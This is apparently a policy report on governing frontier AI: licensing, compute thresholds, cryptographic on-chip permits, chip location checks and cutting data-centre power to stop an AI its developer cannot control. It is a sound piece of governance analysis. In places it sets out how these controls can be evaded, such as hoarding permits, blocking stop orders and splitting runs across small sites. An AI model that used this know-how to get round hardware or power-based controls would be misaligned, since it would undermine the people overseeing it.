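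Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go further. Sanders's office announced their forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary does not mention licences, but if every new model had to pass a review, the effect would be much the same as licensing.

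The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might meet that definition, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any that did. Sanders had earlier proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. A moratorium would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat safe and dangerous projects alike.

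Other recent proposals focus more on inspection. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit the constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. A licensing authority could use the same levels to set licence conditions.

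A column in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, proposes that Congress require frontier developers to obtain a federal licence before selling shares to the public. The licence would include a power to pause training that no supply contract could override. According to the column, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel. A licensing authority would have to expect a company to resist a pause if it must pay for chips whether or not it uses them.

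### Registration without permission

Governments can learn a lot about large AI projects without requiring a licence. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must then meet the safety duties in Article 55, but does not need permission to continue.

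Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres that can supply at least 1 megawatt to their computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own business. Operators would have to give the regulator their details, protect their systems and report serious incidents, but they would not need the regulator's approval to open.

Governments could also register chips. *The AI regulator's toolbox* suggests a list of the largest owners, which would require Nvidia to declare its buyers and cloud providers such as Amazon to declare who rents from them. Regulators could then concentrate on the organisations most likely to build risky systems.

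Registration and licensing differ most when officials do nothing. A registered company can go ahead, while one waiting for a licence cannot. If the authority is slow or short of staff, registration will provide little protection, and licensing will delay harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

A government could start with registration and add licences once it knew more about the industry. Aguirre's plan moves from registration to licences in this way. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also combines the two, with reports on how data centres are used, approval in advance and checks before release.

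### What a threshold should measure

The most common measure is the number of operations used in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate this number before a run starts, which makes it suitable for licensing. But outsiders cannot see the number, and it has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that AI laws assumed ability came mainly from larger training runs just as developers were turning to models that reason for longer before answering.

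Regulators would also have to decide which operations count towards a model's total. A developer can train a large model and then use its answers to train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. Under Aguirre's method, the small model's total includes the computing used to train the large one. Otherwise a developer could license one large model and use it to produce any number of unlicensed ones. The method would be hard to apply consistently because much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, and a developer may not know which model wrote it.

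Outsiders can check chips and megawatts more easily, through inspections and utility records. But both measure what a site could do, and the operator may be using it for something other than training. Megawatts also become less informative as chips improve, because each new generation performs more operations with the same power.

One advantage of financial measures is that companies already keep audited accounts. A threshold based on training cost or revenue also spares most small companies. But a cost threshold weakens as computing gets cheaper, and a revenue threshold can miss unreleased models, as with the AI Kill Switch Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended basing the threshold on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing instead. A modern AI system often combines several models with other software and a lot of computing power, so the size of any one model can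 be misleading. A spending threshold would cover all of a company's work, including models it never released.

Tested ability is the licensing criterion closest to the danger that a licence is meant to prevent, and it would also cover dangerous small models. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Smith points out that even leading developers have found new abilities after training and release. Test results are therefore more useful for deciding whether a developer may continue a run or release a model than for deciding whether the run may start.

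In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress towards those limits by perplexity, a measure partway between compute and ability that indicates how well a model predicts text.

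To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. With N tokens in the passage, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. The test is quick and doesn't require judging whether an answer is good, but the tester must use text the model has not seen before.

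Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, so it can become much better at programming or hacking without predicting ordinary text any better. Both companies would be subject to the limit, so neither is a neutral judge. Still, Kaplan's objection seems strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only threshold for a licence. Perplexity could be a useful extra check on developers' reports.

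### The same run under different thresholds

Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The training time is:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With 10,000 chips, the same calculation gives about 290 days. The developer could train the same model at a much smaller site.

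The power a data centre needs for a given amount of computing capacity depends on its chips. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power for the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 0.86 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need 86 megawatts, and the equivalent of 10,000 would need 8.6. Servers with actual H100s are less efficient. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, which raises the totals to about 128 and 13 megawatts.

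Either run would take about 69 million chip-hours. The computing would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $69 million at $1.

| Threshold | 100,000 chips for 29 days | 10,000 chips for 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training (EU notification, ControlAI's training licence, Aguirre's register) | Caught | Caught |
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in training (2023 US order, 2025 Senate bill) | Exactly on the line | Exactly on the line |
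| More than $100 million of computing (AI Kill Switch Act, before its other conditions) | Caught at $2 an hour, missed at $1 | Caught at $2 an hour, missed at $1 |
| Hardware capable of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second (ControlAI) or 10<sup>18</sup> (Aguirre) | Caught | Caught |
| Cluster equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s (SB 1047) | Caught | Missed |
| 1-megawatt data centre (UK bill) | Caught | Caught |
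| 10-megawatt data centre for the owner's own use (UK bill) | Caught | Caught with H100s, missed with the newer chips |

A developer can avoid a high hardware threshold by using fewer chips for longer, but this doesn't change the total number of operations. The total is harder to check because it requires records for the whole 290 days. A law could use both, with a fairly low hardware threshold to find the sites and an operations threshold to decide which runs need a licence.

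A model that takes ten months to train may also be out of date when it is finished, because the field moves so fast. A company competing for customers would probably not accept that, but a government or a criminal group might. The developer in this example could also avoid the higher threshold by stopping slightly short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, giving up almost nothing. Regulators would therefore need some power to require a licence for runs just below the threshold.

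### The case against licensing

Large AI companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a licensing requirement might protect them from smaller competitors. Supporters usually reply that only the largest companies would need a licence. That is reasonable if the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which few start-ups could reach.

ControlAI's compute licence would apply to hardware capable of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, or about 100 H100-class chips. That much hardware would cost a little over $3 million at Colossus 2's average price, counting the whole site, and a single rack of Nvidia's newer chips can exceed that threshold. Many universities and small cloud companies would therefore need a licence, though few of them could train a frontier model. ControlAI could address this by raising the threshold, but that would make it easier to hide a large training run by spreading it across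 several small sites.

An agency that deals with only a few large companies may also come to share their views, which political scientists call regulatory capture. ControlAI wants the agency's commissioners to serve staggered terms and be divided roughly equally between the two main parties. It would also let the agency fund itself through fees, which would give it a reliable budget but make that budget depend on the companies it regulated. Examiners who worked inside a company for years might grow close to its staff, so the agency would need to rotate them.

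Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that both the industry and its opponents would try to influence a licensing body. Ball also thinks the risks of AI are too varied for one body to handle, and that such a body would have too much power over a technology that the whole economy uses. This is a better argument against licensing every use of AI than against licensing a few very large training runs, where the authority would deal with perhaps a dozen companies.

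Delay is a more immediate problem. The larger run in the example takes 29 days, so a 60-day review would take about twice as long as the training, and a foreign competitor would not have to wait. Legislators could reduce the delay by licensing a developer for several runs at once, or by setting a deadline after which applications are approved automatically. But automatic approval would be dangerous if the authority had too few staff to read the applications in time.

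The United States informally tried licensing in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing for frontier models and stated that it did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small number of companies at the government's request. Ball's newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* described this as licensing in all but name, and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Without a standard, officials had no basis for approving a model, so the safest choice for them was to refuse.

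*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. Opponents of licensing can reasonably see the episode as a warning about how officials use a power to refuse permission. But no licensing law was in place, and a good one would have given the companies published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up a new expert agency for this reason.

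A licensing regime would be difficult to staff. Smith noted in 2024 that most machine-learning experts worked in industry and universities, and few in the federal government. This had hardly improved by June 2026, according to Ball's essay. The administration had hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then fired them within days. Much of the centre's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order.

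An authority could hire private auditors, as financial regulators do, but it would still need people who could tell whether an audit was any good. Licences for data centres and chips would require less of this expertise, because officials can count chips, check locks and read customer records without being able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

American law would limit both inspections and the power to refuse licences. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model or its output as speech. If it does, requiring a licence to publish a model could be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor decided promptly, a judge could quickly review the decision, and the government had to justify any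 refusal. A licensing law for models would probably need similar safeguards.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for a clear trigger and a hearing before a judge in any law that lets the government shut down a model. It mentions a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Such a definition would limit officials' discretion, but they would still need a lot of judgement to predict whether a model that has not yet been trained would cause that much harm.

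Inspectors would often need a warrant too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors could not enter a business without one if the owner refused. The court makes an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing, but it has kept the list short and AI may not qualify. Congress could provide for quick warrants, or give companies a chance to object before handing over their records.

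These limits favour licensing the hardware. Building a data centre or buying chips is not speech in any ordinary sense, and the government already regulates construction, electricity and trade. Aguirre suggests a president could introduce the American rules by executive order, but courts would probably expect a clear act of Congress for a requirement affecting such a large industry.

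## Chips that need permission to run: designs and tests

An on-chip permit would let an authority enforce the withdrawal of a chip licence without seizing the hardware. Each chip would run only while it held a valid, cryptographically signed authorisation, and the authority could halt the chip by not renewing it. Engineers have published several designs since 2024, but none seems to have reached a commercial AI chip. One related control would check a chip's location, and another would limit which other chips it can work with.

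### How a permit works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The authority signs each permit with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Knowing the public key does not help anyone to forge a permit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out one of the simplest versions. It relies on firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, and has five steps:

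1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity, a secret key with which the chip can prove that identity, and a copy of the authority's public key.
2. The authority issues a permit, a small signed file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain amount of computing.
3. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, the chip's name and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any permit it has already used.
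4. If the permit passes, the chip records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a counter. The counter falls with every tick of the chip's internal clock.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another permit. If there isn't one, it does no more work.

The counter measures use rather than calendar time. Petrie's sample permit allows 10<sup>15</sup> ticks, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion ticks per second. If the owner switched the chip off for a month, any unused permits in its memory would still work afterwards. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock its owner could not turn back.

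A chip need not stop completely when its permit expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, also considers letting the chip continue at reduced capacity. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest a fallback under which small groups of chips could keep working, and larger groups could still run models that the authorities had approved in advance. A hospital could then keep using an approved model even if a permit arrived late.

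Petrie and colleagues rule out sending the chip an order to stop, because its owner controls what reaches it and could block the order. If the chip needs permits to keep running, blocking messages only makes it stop sooner.

### Online and offline permits

The authority can issue offline permits in advance, and the owner can load them from a file, so the chip never needs an internet connection. This suits sites that keep their machines off outside networks for security. But an owner can save up permits. Someone with six unused 30-day permits could keep a chip running for half a year after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that before issuing more permits, regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old ones.

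To request an online permit, the chip generates a new random number. The authority then signs a permit that is valid only for that number, so nobody can save it for later or use it on another chip. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses this method. This normally happens over a network, but in an emergency somebody could carry the request and the reply on a storage device. The exchange requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, and Petrie notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that other data could leave with it.

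In the 2025 design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An authority that had cut a site's electricity could therefore keep the chips from running by withholding permits, even if the owner restored the supply. But every chip would need a new permit after an ordinary power failure, when communications might also be down.

### How long a permit should last

Suppose permits last 30 days and each chip gets a new one on the last day. If the authority decides to stop a data centre, a chip that renewed that morning can run for another 30 days. If the renewal dates fall evenly over the month, half the chips will still be working after 15 days. A training run would lose a tenth of its chips in the first three days, but the developer could probably reorganise it around the rest. OpenAI's models were loose for four days during the Hugging Face breach, so refusing to renew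 a 30-day permit would have been far too slow.

Permits that expire sooner allow chips to be stopped faster, but they also make accidental stops more likely, because a chip reacts the same way whether the authority has refused a new permit or a network fault has delayed it. Any extra time allowed to protect the owner from a fault also delays a deliberate stop.

The table assumes that operators renew early and that each permit runs for its full length from the moment of renewal. The last column applies to the earlier example of a 29-day training run on 100,000 chips, with an illustrative failure rate of one renewal in a million going wrong in a way that stops the chip.

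| Permit length | Renewed every | Longest interruption that no chip would notice | Time to stop after a refusal | Chips stopped by mistake during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 23 to 30 days | Probably none |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days | About 3 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 18 to 24 hours | About 12 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | About 280 |

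For comparison, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports on a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, the 100,000-chip run would need about 36 replacements. Daily permits would add a modest number of interruptions, but hourly permits would make permit errors a much bigger problem than broken chips. One stopped chip can hold up the whole run because the others need its results to continue.

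A failure of the permit service would be worse. With hourly permits, a fault lasting more than 45 minutes would start to shut down every chip that depended on the service, including chips running models for hospitals or banks. An attacker could cause this by keeping the service offline, without forging a permit. Petrie therefore recommends permits that last for days, to leave time to restore communication by another route.

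An authority could also issue long permits in normal times and shorter ones when it was worried. Petrie and colleagues propose adjustable intervals for a similar requirement, under which a chip would stop working unless it installed a firmware update every three months or so. But shortening the interval would not affect permits that owners already hold. On-chip permits are therefore better suited to enforcing the withdrawal of a licence, or making stolen chips useless, than to stopping a model that is already causing damage, which the operator's own controls could do much faster.

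### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, which proves that the right chip has answered, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways, so:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

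Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correct reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely follow a straight line.

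A fast reply to a landmark shows that the chip is near it, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The method therefore needs landmarks fairly close to where the chips should be. Petrie and colleagues expect it to usually identify the country, although a landmark very near the chip could give a more precise location. It works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track a shipment or find chips in a warehouse.

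Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a figure of less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both papers draw on the same 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, so their figures probably differ because they include different things. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the cost of a single large data centre.

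A clever opponent may still distort the measurement or take over a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks, a register of where each chip belongs, and video or physical inspections when a result looks wrong. Inspections also have weaknesses. In a smuggling case that American prosecutors brought in 2026, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors correctly labelled but non-working copies of servers.

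An ordinary location check does not stop a chip from running, but Petrie and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the chip works only after confirming that it is near a trusted landmark. This is in effect a permit with a geographical condition, and whoever ran the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by not responding to it.

### Limiting the links between chips

Frontier training requires chips to exchange data constantly, so a government could try to prevent it by restricting the connections between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one option, which is to reduce how much data a chip can exchange with others. Another option, known as a "fixed set", lets a chip communicate fully only with a particular group of chips.

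*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how encryption could restrict chips to exchanging data within an approved group. The operator first declares which chips will exchange data. A small security processor beside each chip then asks an outside authority to approve the connections and provide the partners' public keys. The processor encrypts everything the chip sends so that only those partners can read it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

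Unlike a permit, a fixed set could work for years without any contact with the authority, and it would not shut a chip down by mistake. But the limit would have to allow the few dozen chips that one copy of a frontier model may need. It would also do little about a finished model that was already running. Link limits would therefore be useful mainly for chips sold to customers who want to run models but not train large ones.

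### What engineers have designed and tested

The current designs grew out of two studies published in early 2024. Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, and Gabriel Kulp led a study at the RAND Corporation. Both studies proposed chips that would stop working without an up-to-date permit, and the RAND study also described the fixed set. According to Petrie, the two studies surveyed the possible controls broadly and left the details of a specific design to others.

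Petrie's firmware design followed in April 2024. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, including a check that rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, both new chips and those already sold could use permits within a year. This would require the manufacturer's help, because nobody else can sign the firmware. The paper did not test the design on a chip.

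Papers from 2025, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describe a more ambitious design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A tamper-detecting enclosure would contain the AI chip and a separate security processor, which could check permits, count the operations used in training or enforce other rules. If somebody broke in, the enclosure could erase the chip's secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

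Most of this remains a plan. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These could help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but a system that can refuse permission would need much more development. Heat is one practical obstacle. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out.

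Petrie's 2025 design places thousands of small security circuits throughout the chip. Each controls a minor but necessary operation and needs its own permits, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit would use about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. This looks like the strongest of the permit designs, but it too exists only on paper, and a flaw in the circuits could stop chips that had valid permits.

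*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware expert who said that people with physical possession of some commercial security chips have defeated their protections. Permits could still be useful, because Petrie's aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a method that was slow and expensive for each chip might not help an attacker much. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. Settling this would require outside teams to attack real hardware.

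The evidence for location checks is better. Engineers have tried a rudimentary version on H100 chips, and Nvidia has developed its own, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The H100 trial showed that existing chips can support the basic method, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would withstand a determined smuggler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software location checks as feasible in the near term, but finds that hardware versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

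### How long it would take

New hardware takes much longer than a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full change would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start serious work. If they had started in December 2026, it would be complete between August 2030 and late 2034.

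The second stage is fairly short because the industry has grown quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the security hardware, older chips would make up about 11 per cent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9. Slower growth would make the transition longer. The older chips would also keep working, with as much combined computing power as the whole industry had when the change began.

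A government could shorten the wait by adding equipment to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre, with one that enforces the rules. The new card would be easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip. Seals and cameras might partly make up for this weakness in a country where inspectors can visit.

### Objections from Nvidia and China

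In late July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The experts may have been discussing proposals like Petrie's, not features of chips already on sale.

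Nvidia replied within days, in both English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure in equipment used for medical scans, air traffic radar and much else. Reber cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found serious flaws, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia preferred optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

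Supporters of permits have reasonable answers to part of this. The FlexHEG designers want to publish the design so that outsiders can check it for hidden functions, which distinguishes it from a secret backdoor. Owners would also know about the permits before buying the chips. Petrie would reduce the danger of a stolen signing key by requiring several independent parties to approve each permit and using different keys for different batches of chips. A rule could also apply only to data-centre chips, which would exempt medical scanners and games consoles.

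But none of this completely removes the single point of failure. The chips would still depend on somebody continuing to issue permits, and the same government could pressure all the approving parties. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against short-lived permits that every chip has to renew through one service, but much weaker against a location check, which can fail without stopping anything.

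China's concern is harder to answer, because a chip that needed US permission to run would give the United States real power over the chip's foreign owners. Chinese companies would have a good reason to buy domestic chips instead, and buyers in friendly countries might hesitate too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several countries could share control of the permits. That might reassure buyers, but the United States could no longer stop a chip on its own, and that power is the main reason some Americans support the idea.

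### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Congress has so far concentrated on finding chips rather than disabling them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat chip smuggling, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to make sellers verify the location of the advanced AI chips they export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

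Descriptions of the bill differ. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification". ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and accepts some existing security practices. Most likely, the bill requires a location check but leaves the method open. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Signals would be the hardest to evade, and a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them the cheapest.

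The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. It had already confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence software could show what country a chip was in, which supports Foster's view that the technology is feasible.

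Nvidia announced that software in December 2025 as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, as Congress investigated its exports, Nvidia said that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Export officials could then check that the chips were genuine and in the right place. This is a change from August 2025, when Nvidia defended monitoring software by saying that customers could choose whether to use it.

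The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than some individual data centres hold. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. It should therefore be more useful for checking customers who cooperate than for finding chips that have disappeared.

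The Chip Security Act could soon make such checks compulsory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 congressional leaders gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Even then, officials who found a chip in the wrong country could not turn it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and require the chip to verify the licence before connecting.

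## What outages show about cutting a data centre's power

Cutting a data centre's power could be a simple way to stop an AI system that its developer can no longer control, since every AI chip needs electricity and no commercial one needs a permit to run yet. Nobody appears to have tried this on such a system. The nearest evidence comes from Northern Virginia, where large groups of data centres have suddenly left the grid three times since July 2024, switching to backup power each time.

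### The Virginia disturbances

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Dominion Energy supplies most of their electricity, and PJM Interconnection operates the wider grid, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line and then automatically reconnected it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so reconnecting the line caused five more short circuits, making six in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for less than a tenth of a second, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

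About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 sites were involved. The sites disconnected themselves, without any action by utility equipment. Many data centres count voltage dips and switch to backup power if they detect three within about a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment. Staff at these sites have to reconnect the load by hand, and it did not return for hours.

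A similar disturbance followed on 17 February 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 megawatts, but NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. In the Dominion abstract *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, Rice attributes the company's recent events to faults on 230-kilovolt lines and says staff had to correct the resulting voltage spikes manually.

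The largest disturbance began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Badly tightened bolts had apparently caused the sleeve to overheat. Dominion's preliminary timeline, published with Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, shows 2,970 megawatts leaving the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened. This loss raised the voltage across the area, and another 1,099 megawatts left 67 seconds later. PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage, although the breakers' last attempts to restore the line, a few seconds earlier, may have contributed.

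PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area. This is slightly less than the two waves added together, perhaps because some load had returned between them. PJM and Dominion reported the megawatts but not the number of sites involved.

### What a sudden disconnection does to the grid

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large customer stops drawing power, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

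In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. NERC concluded that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level, so the headline about narrowly avoided power cuts seems too strong. In July 2026 the frequency peaked at 60.092. PJM told power stations to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. Dominion lowered the voltage, partly with automatic equipment and partly by hand, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, but PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

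The grid coped, but the demand lost had more than doubled in two years, and it could grow further. The two main groups of data centres in Northern Virginia have a combined maximum load of about 6,400 megawatts. In spring 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and similar loads (NERC, 2026). It had studied many such losses since 2022, and the industry's planning studies had predicted none of them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

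An authority that cut off many data centres at once could cause the same problem. Cutting off a single site is much less dangerous, because even the largest AI data centres draw around 1,000 megawatts, which is less load than the grid lost in July 2024. With a few minutes' warning, PJM could also reduce generation first and disconnect the site in stages. NERC notes that operators need to control reconnection too, because a large load that returns all at once can push demand above supply.

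New rules should make accidental disconnections less common. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disturbance, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for such loads by the end of the year. Rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage dips are due in 2027.

NERC's draft would also require data-centre owners and operators to register with it if their site draws at least 50 megawatts and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. Officials would then at least know whom to call in an emergency.

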